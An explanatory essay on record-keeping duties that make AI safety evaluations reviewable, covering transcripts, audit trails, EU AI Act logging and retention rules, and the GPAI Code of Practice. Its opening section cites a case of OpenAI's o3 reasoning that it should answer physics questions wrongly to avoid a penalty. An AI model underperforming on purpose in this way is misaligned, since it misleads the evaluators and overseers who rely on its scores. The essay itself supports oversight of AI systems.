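# Record-keeping duties that make AI safety evidence reviewable

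## What makes a safety record reviewable

Record-keeping duties oblige an organisation to write down what it does, keep what it wrote, and let outsiders inspect it. Stockbrokers, auditors and drug makers have worked under such duties for decades. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to extend them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a chemical or biological weapon, and publish the results in documents usually called system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for these documents, notes that they often leave out basic details of method. A reader who doubts a published result has to go to the records behind it. A record is information that people or machines capture at or near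 the time of an event and keep as evidence of it.

### One number and what lies behind it

In an invented example, a developer reports that its new model solved 3 of 40 hazardous tasks, with 10 attempts at each, and concludes that the model adds little danger. The tasks are break-ins to practice computer networks. The model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the replies. Each attempt leaves a transcript, which is the full record of inputs, outputs and tool actions, so there should be 400 transcripts.

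The summary is ambiguous because "solved" has at least two meanings. It may mean that the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, or that it succeeded every time. Requiring success every time suits a customer-service agent, which has to be reliable, but it is the wrong rule for a hazard, because a single successful attempt is enough to break into a network. Even if one success counts as solving the task, ten failures are weaker evidence of inability than they look, because a model with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about one time in eighteen.

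Published summaries seldom include enough detail to settle such points. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 published results, covering some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. At least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. Where both the developer and an outside party had published results for the same model and benchmark, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, while the developers filled in none. The audit covered benchmarks of all kinds, so it is only indirect evidence about hazard tests.

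The summary depends on the scoring code, the program that determines whether an attempt counts as a success. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that this code can fail without any visible sign. On a public ranking of AI agents, one general-purpose agent trailed a specialised rival by 13 points on a set of airline customer-service tasks. The scoring code ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way, and the general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently. The system stored about half of that agent's attempts as failures without ever scoring them. The gap closed once Liu scored them under the benchmark's own rule. The same fault could have affected the 370 attempts on the 37 unsolved tasks in the invented example, and the published figure would not show it.

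The version of the scoring code matters too. Liu rescored saved transcripts from a second benchmark with newer releases of its official code. One correct and publicly announced fix moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A faulty check in the rescoring tool cut four other scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. Liu could find these faults only by recomputing the scores from lower-level records.

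Transcripts let a reviewer investigate why the 37 tasks failed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to treat a zero success rate over many trials as a warning of a broken task or scoring program before they conclude that the model is incapable. The model may also have refused the tasks. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents based on 9 models. One model had refused roughly 30% of the tasks by typing its refusal into the tool meant for answers, which a pass/fail score would count as inability.

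*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many more such cases. Its own study of an airline benchmark found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, and dropping those tasks roughly doubled the average score of 13 agents, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The paper also cites a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because performing too well would bring a penalty. Scores can also be too high, as when some hacking agents found the answers to their tasks in online blogs. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether the invented model's three successes overstate its skill or its 37 failures understate it.

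A reviewer does not need to read all 400 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 transcripts with no flaws found are enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more, if the human reader catches four in five flaws. For an AI scanner that catches only half, the number rises to about 120. The calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent, but ten attempts at one task will tend to share that task's flaws. It also assumes that the reviewer draws the sample from the complete set, so it does not hold if the developer chooses the transcripts.

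Reviewers also need to know exactly what the developer tested. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will score low whether or not it could do the work, and users may later find a way around the refusals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists undisclosed prompt engineering as a threat to a study's credibility, since small changes in wording can alter results substantially. Tools and limits also affect results. Kirgis and colleagues report that supplying a missing tool often raises performance by more than 10%, and that hacking agents keep improving as the amount of text they can read and write grows by orders of magnitude, so a score of 3 out of 40 under a tight enough limit would mostly reflect the limit.

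Records of abandoned runs are the most likely to be missing. An evaluation run is one execution of a test on one version of a model with fixed settings. Suppose each run has a one-in-ten chance of producing a result of 3 or lower by luck alone. A developer who made seven independent runs and published only the lowest result would have a better than even chance of reporting 3 or lower.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) study the reverse problem, in which a company tests many variants privately and publishes the highest score. They cite the 27 variants of Llama 4 that Meta tested before one release. An outsider cannot simply correct for such selection, because the correction depends on how many variants there were and how similar they were. In the scenarios they modelled, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19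 independent ones. Their method shows how much hidden selection there could be before a claim no longer holds, but establishing how much took place would require a list of runs that includes the abandoned ones.

### Records and descriptions

Medicines regulators have had to define the parts of a test record carefully, and their terms also apply to AI. The UK regulator MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) describes raw data as the "first-capture of information". In the example, the raw data are the model's outputs and the replies of its tools, before anyone has selected, scored or summarised them.

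Metadata are data that give a record its context. The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the example of the number 23 in its guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). The number is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". A transcript likewise needs its date, model version, prompts, tool settings and scoring code version attached.

A log is a sequence of events that a system records automatically. An audit trail is a time-stamped history of who created, changed or deleted a record, and it keeps the earlier values. In the example, the log would show the commands the model issued. If an engineer later changed attempt 212 from a pass to a fail, the audit trail would show both values, the engineer's name and the time. The MHRA also expects it to record the reason for the change.

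An automatically recorded log can still be false. In the archives Liu examined, 68% of 2,334 airline records attributed the scoring program's actions to the agent. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed a complete correct solution. To guard against this kind of error, drug regulators ask for validation, which is documented proof that a computer system does what it is meant to do, including keeping its records intact.

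Technical documentation is a written description of a system and its testing, prepared to show that the system meets the rules. Its writer knows the result and the reader's expectations, and decides what is relevant. Records made during the work are created before the result is known, and can contradict the description. Reviewers need both, because 400 transcripts would be nearly impossible to interpret without an account of the test's purpose. But a better description cannot replace missing records. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying tests. The MHRA similarly warns that summary reports passed between organisations may lack critical supporting data and metadata.

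### Four duties

Keeping records involves four separate obligations, though laws often treat it as one. A developer can meet some of them while failing the others.

The duty to create a record determines whether the evidence exists. The duty to retain it sets a period during which nobody may discard it. The duty to protect its integrity covers later changes to the record. Some systems prevent changes. For example, WORM ("write once, read many") storage does not let anyone overwrite or erase a saved record. Other systems are tamper-evident, which means they allow people to detect a later alteration or deletion even if nothing prevents it. The duty to produce the record requires its keeper to hand it over on request. US drug rules, as the FDA sets them out, impose all four duties in separate provisions: firms must document certain work as they perform it, retain originals or true copies, secure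 backup data against alteration and loss, and let inspectors review and copy the records.

People most often confuse the duty to create records with the duty to produce them on request. If a developer saved only the final scores, a regulator with sweeping powers to demand documents can get only those scores, even though the developer has hidden nothing. Public administration has long had this problem. The Information and Privacy Commissioners of Canada investigate complaints every year about requests for records that should exist but do not, and they argue that officials who fail to document key decisions deny citizens their right of access. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2016) attributes the problem partly to an emerging habit of making decisions orally. The proposed remedy is a duty to document decisions, separate from the right to request records.

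Retention rules have a similar gap. Ten years of safe storage for a summary preserves a summary.

### Three ways a record fails

A safety record can fail in three ways. It may never have been made, it may have been altered or deleted, or it may be accurate but misleading because someone selected it from a larger set and left out the rest. These failures call for different defences, and a strong defence against one can be useless against another.

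Technology handles alteration better than it handles other record-keeping failures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if anything in the file does. Public log systems such as Certificate Transparency build on this. Hashes don't help when the developer never saved a transcript, so a reviewer also needs a way to notice missing records. The FDA's guidance includes a simple one, a bound notebook with numbered pages, which makes a missing page easy to spot.

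Selection is harder to catch because every record the reviewer sees is genuine. The earthquake data for Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant had this problem. Leaving data out can also be proper; an attempt cut short by a server crash, for example, provides little evidence about the model. The MHRA allows firms to exclude data on documented scientific grounds but requires them to keep it so that a reviewer can judge the decision. It also wants reviewers to ask, "is this the only data generated as part of this activity?" The FDA forbids what it calls testing into compliance, which is repeating a test on different samples until one passes. AI developers can have honest reasons to repeat a test, such as a repaired tool or a better prompt, so a count of runs doesn't prove misconduct by itself, but reviewers can use it to identify which runs need an explanation.

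### Six questions for any record-keeping regime

1. **What must the organisation record?** A rule may ask for the 400 transcripts, the scores, or only a statement that testing took place.
2. **When must it make the record?** The FDA expects laboratories to save data after each step, including incomplete and aborted ones, because a record assembled at the end leaves time to choose.
3. **How long must it keep the record?** A period that runs out before harm comes to light is of little use to an investigator.
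4. **How would anyone detect alteration or deletion?** An internal audit trail offers less assurance if the person who wrote the record can also switch the trail off.
5. **Who may see the original?** Mohl and colleagues cite an automated audit that found 91.7% of one benchmark's known flaws with full transcripts, against 83.3% without them. On another benchmark, where only summaries of the transcripts were available, the benefit was inconsistent.
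6. **What follows if the record is missing or false?**

The fifth question faces a serious objection in AI because a transcript of a hazardous task may itself teach a dangerous method. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave such details out of the public report if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, receives them and the report includes a statement from that body. This keeps the details secret, but everyone else has to trust the independent body.

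The answer to the sixth question determines whether a missing record helps or hurts the party that should have kept it. If a regulator can act only on proof of wrongdoing, a developer with something to hide is better off with no record than with a bad one. By contrast, under the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a scientist's failure to provide research records can in some circumstances count as evidence of misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*.

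## The EU AI Act's documentation and logging rules for high-risk systems

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act's main documentation and logging duties cover "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their use regardless of how powerful the underlying model is.

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations and What Enterprises Must Do* gives CV screening, admissions scoring and automated credit checks as common examples of listed uses. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is listed. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, that provider must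 still document its reasoning before sale, and national authorities can ask to see it.

The duties fall on the system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

### Documentation before sale

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system reaches the market and must then keep it up to date. Besides a description of the system, Annex IV requires some of the underlying evidence. On testing, the provider must supply:

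- the validation and testing procedures, with information about the data used and their main characteristics;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness, compliance with the Act's other requirements and potentially discriminatory impacts, with an account of why the performance metrics suit the system;
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used;
- the computing resources used for testing;
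- "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

The Annex requires test reports to be dated and signed, but its wording leaves unclear whether test logs must be too. It also doesn't define a test log, so a provider could submit either a full transcript of every attempt or a table of scores. Because the file must include "all" test reports, a provider may not leave out an unfavourable one. But nothing in the Annex obliges a provider to write a report on every run, so a file could formally comply without any record of a run abandoned halfway.

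Smaller companies may provide the elements listed in Annex IV in a simplified manner. The Parliament and Council extended this option to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, and told the Commission to design the simplified form. How much test evidence these firms must provide will depend on that form. The Commission can also amend Annex IV under Article 11(3) as technology develops, so it could define test logs more precisely without a new law.

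### Logging during use

Technical documentation covers the system as the provider built and tested it. Article 12 addresses later events by requiring that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification that nobody planned for at the initial assessment. They must also support post-market monitoring, which is the provider's review of how the system performs after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation.

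Lawmakers went into detail for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which typically means matching faces from a camera against a database. Its logs must contain at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

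With these four items, an investigator could reconstruct much of a wrongful identification, including who confirmed it. A missed identification is harder to reconstruct because the Act requires inputs to be logged only if they produced a match.

The Act has no such list for any other high-risk system. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, says the law gives no specific guidance on what data to record. It advises providers to work from their risk assessment by identifying the situations that could cause harm, deciding which events would reveal each one, and weighing the burden of logging those events against the benefit.

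There is a decent argument for letting developers decide what to log. The international logging standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), notes that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that logging costs money and can slow the system down. A list of events written for CV screeners would also suit a medical device badly. The drawback is that companies choose what evidence will exist of faults in their own products.

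### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system enters the market or first goes into service. This period can expire while customers are still using the system. The documentation includes the technical documentation, the records of the provider's quality management system, the EU declaration of conformity (the provider's formal statement that the system complies) and, where an outside assessor took part, the assessor's decisions and the changes it approved. Member states decide how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt.

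Logs have a much shorter minimum retention period. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. Other EU or national law can change that period, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. Neither article specifies when the six months begin, but the natural reading is that they run from when each log entry is created.

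A hypothetical case shows how the two periods interact. A company brings a CV-screening system to market in January 2028. On 1 March, an employer uses the system, which ranks an applicant near the bottom because it treats her parental leave as a gap in employment. The employer tells her that it used a high-risk AI system, as Article 26 requires. She gradually comes to suspect why she was rejected, and complains to the national authority on 1 December, nine months later.

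| Record | Who holds it | Minimum period | Status on 1 December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test logs and signed test reports | Provider | 10 years from market entry | Must exist |
| Quality management records and declaration of conformity | Provider | 10 years from market entry | Must exist |
| Log of how the system handled her application | Provider or employer, whichever controls it | 6 months | May be gone since 1 September |
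| Working copy of the version that ranked her | Nobody has to | None in these articles | May be gone |

No outside assessor would have a file either, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses for which the Act involves an assessor.

The authority could therefore read how the system performed on test applicants before sale, including its accuracy for particular groups. It might find that the provider never tested for career gaps. But the applicant's case depends on what score she received, what input produced it, and whether a recruiter looked at the ranking before accepting it, and the authority could not see any of these.

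Her lawyer would have two arguments that the employer should still have the logs. The first is that six months is only a minimum, and a period "appropriate" to recruitment has to allow for how slowly rejected applicants discover a problem. This is reasonable, but it gives the employer no specific period to plan for, and the employer may first hear it after deleting the logs. The second is that national law set a longer period. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves room for this by letting member states keep or introduce laws more favourable to workers. But data protection law may limit how long the employer can keep the logs, since a log about a named applicant is personal data.

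The mismatch is greater where one company makes both the recruitment system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The Commission's AI Office then supervises the system, under powers that the Parliament and Council spelled out in the Omnibus. Its officials can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain all data they consider necessary. They can also impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. But a retention order in month nine cannot recover logs that the company lawfully deleted in month seven. For most of those five years, the Office could therefore punish an infringement when the company no longer has to keep the best evidence of it.

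Deleting logs too early is an offence, and Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook* puts the maximum fine for a deployer's breach of Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. Companies under the AI Office's supervision can also be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. However, none of the five articles on documentation and logs lets an authority treat a missing log as evidence against the party that should have kept it.

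### Protection against alteration, and the unfinished standards

Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 contain no rule against rewriting a log during the six months it must be kept, although retention periods matter less if logs can be changed unnoticed. They do not require write-once (WORM) storage, hashes or the kind of audit trail that drug makers must keep. Annex IV requires a description of the system's cybersecurity measures, but a provider can describe its defences against outside attackers without addressing what its own staff could do to the logs.

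The EU often leaves such detail to technical standards. Since 1985, the European Ombudsman explains, legislators have confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and let standards bodies work out the rest. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must describe its alternative in the technical documentation.

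Two logging standards are in preparation. The European one, *prEN 18229-1* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), was drafted with Article 12 in mind. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is far more demanding than the wording of Article 12.

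The same draft would also help the rejected applicant. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Losing a job opportunity may well be irreversible, and the draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. The retention period would then probably cover the nine months. But the provider decides whether the harm is irreversible, and a provider that classified a missed interview as reversible would avoid the longer period.

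The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers what to log and who may access the logs. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the draft standard calls for timestamps, component identifiers, error codes and the steps the system took to recover from a failure. Much of this suits software that fails visibly, but the CV screener returned a ranking as designed and produced no error code. Other clauses are more relevant to the screener, because the draft's triggers for logging include the outcome of a user's request, the detection of unwanted bias and manual intervention.

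VDE reports that organisations must set rules for who can read, write or delete logs, and must keep secure backups of the logs they need for legal purposes. Such rules stop employees who lack permission, but do little against a manager who has permission to delete logs and a reason to do so, unless a separate record shows what the manager did. The European draft has a clause on log protection and defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so the final text could close this gap. Overall, the two drafts specify what logs should contain better than they specify how to protect them.

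Neither standard was finished by the summer of 2026. On 28 May, CEN opened the enquiry in which national bodies comment and vote on the European draft. The Serbian standards institute's notice, *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), gives 27 July as the closing date. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final-draft stage. Longterm Wiki reports that the European standards bodies had adopted exceptional measures to deliver their AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026. But the catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, and the entry for the European adoption of the ISO text gives 14 June 2027. Unless CEN publishes early, providers will still have two drafts and no harmonised logging standard at the end of 2026.

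### The delay

Late standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

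The Parliament and Council justify the delay on the grounds that the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late. They argue that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. This is persuasive for Article 12, because a provider that built its logging in 2026 would have had to guess what an adequate log contains, and might have had to rebuild its logging a year later.

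The argument is less persuasive for the other duties. A company can date and sign a test report, store its documentation for ten years and keep its logs for six months without a European standard. Lawmakers could have kept those duties on the original timetable and postponed only the rest.

The delay also gave providers sixteen more months to bring recruitment systems to market that are exempt from the high-risk rules. The rules do not cover systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Parliament and Council clarified that a provider that lawfully sold even one copy before that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. If the CV screener had first gone on sale in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and its design had stayed the same, the Act would not have required any of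 the records in the table. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer's system has no such deadline.

### Why most frontier evaluations fall outside

Even when they apply in full, these rules will not cover most tests of frontier models. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The developer in the earlier example, whose model solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks, was testing what the model could do before anyone had given it a specific purpose. Testing whether a model can break into networks does not give it a high-risk purpose, such as recruitment or use as a safety component in a medical device. Annex IV therefore does not require the developer to keep the 400 transcripts or sign a report about them.

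If the developer builds a CV screener on that model and sells it, Annex IV applies to the screener, and the developer must explain how it used the pre-trained model and keep the test logs. But those tests would cover how the screener ranks applicants, so the file would still not include the hacking transcripts.

If another company builds the screener, the model's supplier must agree in writing to give that company the information and technical access it needs to comply. This obligation covers only what the screener's compliance requires. The Act places separate duties on providers of the models themselves.

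## EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply however a model is used, so they can cover tests that the high-risk rules miss, such as the 40 hacking tasks in the earlier example. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models that could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules.

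### What the Act requires

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk.

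*Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must assess and reduce the risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model. They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and they must protect the model against attack.

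*Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain. For testing, it requires "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", along with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. A provider that has done adversarial testing must describe that too. The developer in the example could meet these requirements with a few pages that explain its 40 tasks and report that the model solved 3.

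Annex IV, by contrast, requires the maker of software that ranks job applicants to supply test logs and signed test reports. EU law thus requires more original test evidence for this software than for a model that may be able to break into computer networks. Articles 53 and 55 and Annex XI also set no retention period and do not prohibit altering the documentation. The Commission can itself amend the list in Annex XI, as it can Annex IV, and could add transcripts.

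### A voluntary code

Most of the detail is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary. Companies that sign it can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it, while those that don't must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

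Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the Code. By September 2026 the Commission's list, which can lag behind new signatures, had 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list, so the Code's record-keeping measures do not bind them.

### The records that signatories must keep

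The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) covers basic facts about a model, such as its architecture, training data and energy use. Under Measure 1.1, signatories must have this documentation ready when the model reaches the market. They must update it when the facts change and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market. An official can then compare the documentation from launch with later versions, but would have to know to ask for an older version, because under Measure 1.2, signatories answer requests with the most up-to-date information.

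Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the documentation for quality and integrity, and to protect it from "unintended alterations". That wording covers a corrupted file or an accidental overwrite, but it fits poorly when an employee deliberately rewrites an unfavourable passage. The general duty to control integrity might cover deliberate rewriting, but the Measure specifies no way to detect it and only encourages signatories to follow established technical standards.

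*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is more important for hazard tests. It centers on the Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The signatory normally submits the report by the time the model reaches the market, redacting only what national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary. Signatories must also attach a changelog to each update of the report, giving the date, the version number and the reasons for the change.

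Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The report must also explain how the signatory ran and scored each evaluation, and how it tried to draw out the model's full ability. Because the requirement covers all relevant results, a developer that ran its test seven times and preferred the lowest score would still have to report the other six. However, the developer judges which results are relevant, and the Code does not require a numbered list of runs that would let an official notice a missing one.

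For serious incidents, signatories must record the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that contributed. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must submit its first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

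Measure 10.1 requires signatories to write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, and to keep them for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. Signatories must also "keep track of" the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment.

| Record | Measure | Minimum retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model documentation, including earlier versions | 1.1 (transparency) | Until 10 years after market entry |
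| Descriptions of evaluations, results and safety measures | 10.1 (safety) | 10 years after market entry |
| Documentation of serious incidents | 9.4 (safety) | 5 years |
| Processes and key decisions in risk assessment | 10.1 (safety) | None clearly stated |
| Full transcripts of evaluations | None directly | None stated |

### What five samples can show

The Code does give the AI Office some original evidence. Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must also include any transcript that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk, which should cover the attempts in which the model broke into a network. The random samples are therefore most useful for finding problems the developer missed or did not mention.

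They are too few to find an uncommon problem. Suppose that 2% of the 400 transcripts, or 8 of them, contain a fault such as a success that the scoring code recorded as a failure. The chance that five random transcripts are all sound is

(392/400) × (391/399) × (390/398) × (389/397) × (388/396) ≈ 0.90.

The samples would include a faulty transcript only about 10% of the time. If the reader recognises four in five faults, the chance of catching one falls to about 8%.

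| Share of the 400 transcripts with a fault | Faulty transcripts | Chance that five samples include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 10% |
| 10% | 40 | 41% |
| 30% | 120 | 83% |
| 50% | 200 | 97% |

Five samples would probably expose gross errors, such as a model that refused 30% of its tasks or scoring code that left half of the attempts unscored. But five clean transcripts rule out, with 95% confidence, only a fault that affects about 45% or more of the set. Mohl and colleagues put the number needed to rule out a 5% flaw rate at about 75 transcripts. The five samples are also drawn from the whole evaluation, so they miss at least 35 of the 40 tasks.

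The drafters, Samwald and colleagues, present the five samples as a way to help outsiders interpret the results, not as an audit, and they let the AI Office demand "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 8 faulty transcripts, the Office would need 124 of the 400. However, the signatory draws the samples, and the Code does not require it to prove that the draw was random. The Office can also get further samples only if the transcripts still exist.

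### Whether anyone must keep the transcripts

The right to further samples is the best argument that signatories must keep full transcripts. A company that deleted its transcripts the day after submitting the Model Report could not supply more samples from that evaluation, and running the test again would produce transcripts of different attempts. The Measure therefore implies some duty to retain the originals. It does not specify for how long, and a company could argue that the duty ends once the AI Office has finished reading the report.

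The ten-year period in Measure 10.1 is a weaker basis. It applies to a "detailed description" of the evaluations, "including their results". Measure 7.3 covers results and samples of inputs and outputs in separate clauses, which suggests that the drafters used "results" to mean the findings. One could still argue that the results of a test include everything the model wrote.

The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which its glossary defines as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Signatories may show this by releasing "adequate amounts of model evaluation data" to the AI Office, though that phrase could mean only the test questions. They may instead rely on other evidence, such as a successful reproduction by a third party or the use of publicly available tools. Reproduction also cannot replace the original record. If a second run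 solved 5 tasks instead of 3, officials would still need the 400 transcripts from the first run to learn whether chance or a scoring error explained the difference.

Several other passages imply that transcripts exist during an evaluation. The glossary gives "detailed inspection of trajectories" as one way to show that a result is sound. Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support for teams to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Neither passage requires anyone to keep the transcripts afterwards.

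Tests by outside evaluators create a further gap. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external test without the evaluator's express permission. This rule protects the test, because a developer with the questions could train its next model on them. But the evaluator may hold the only transcripts, and the Code does not require evaluators, who are not signatories, to keep them.

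Transcripts of an actual incident have better protection. If an agent attacked another company's computers during an evaluation, the record of what it did would very likely be part of the incident documentation and be kept for five years. But most safety claims rest on transcripts in which the model tried something dangerous and failed, and the Code sets no retention period for those.

The security rules in Appendix 4 require signatories to register every device that stores an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and to encrypt those parameters. These rules are meant to prevent theft and sabotage of the model, and the appendix contains no comparable rules for evaluation records.

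The AI Office could still read the Code as requiring signatories to keep transcripts. Signatories accept that the Code should be interpreted according to its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and the Office could reasonably argue that nobody can assess a disputed result without the transcripts. Until the Office adopts that reading, a signatory can defend deleting them on the grounds that the Code sets retention periods for other records but not for transcripts.

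### Decisions compiled on request

The retention of key decisions has a related weakness. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory need not gather the evidence of its processes and decisions in one place and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request". It must keep track of the information in the meantime, so it may not invent a record later. But the ten-year period most naturally covers only the descriptions listed above the sentence that sets it, because the passage on decisions comes after that sentence.

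Measure 10.1 does not require the company to hand over the messages in which engineers argued about whether to rerun a test, to date them or to keep them for any fixed time. There is a good case for leaving those messages scattered, because they are better evidence than a tidy file that the legal department wrote afterwards, and collecting them all in advance would be expensive. But a summary written after the AI Office has asked its question could meet the measure's wording, even if it left out the people who had objected to the decision.

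Samwald and colleagues recognise this danger elsewhere in the Code, where they warn that relevant information about serious incidents "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident. They conclude that companies must track this information beforehand. The same reasoning applies to a decision to discard a run or accept a risk, which may look unimportant until something goes wrong.

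### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can now require a provider to hand over its documentation and "any additional information" needed to assess compliance. This wording is broad enough to include transcripts and internal messages.

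If the information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to test the model itself or through independent experts. This power partly makes up for missing records, because officials could give the model the 40 hacking tasks again. But a new test would not show what the developer saw in the original, and it would need the same version of the model. The Code does not require companies to keep old versions.

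Article 101 of the Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not a separate ground for a fine, although the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets the amount. A signatory that discarded its evaluation descriptions after three years would break the Code, but the Commission could fine it only after linking the loss to a breach of the Act.

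*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. The European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, parameters and hosting infrastructure, and can inspect and change the system's state while using it. This access may include "all levels of access granted to employees", so officials need not accept a restricted version that the developer has prepared for outsiders.

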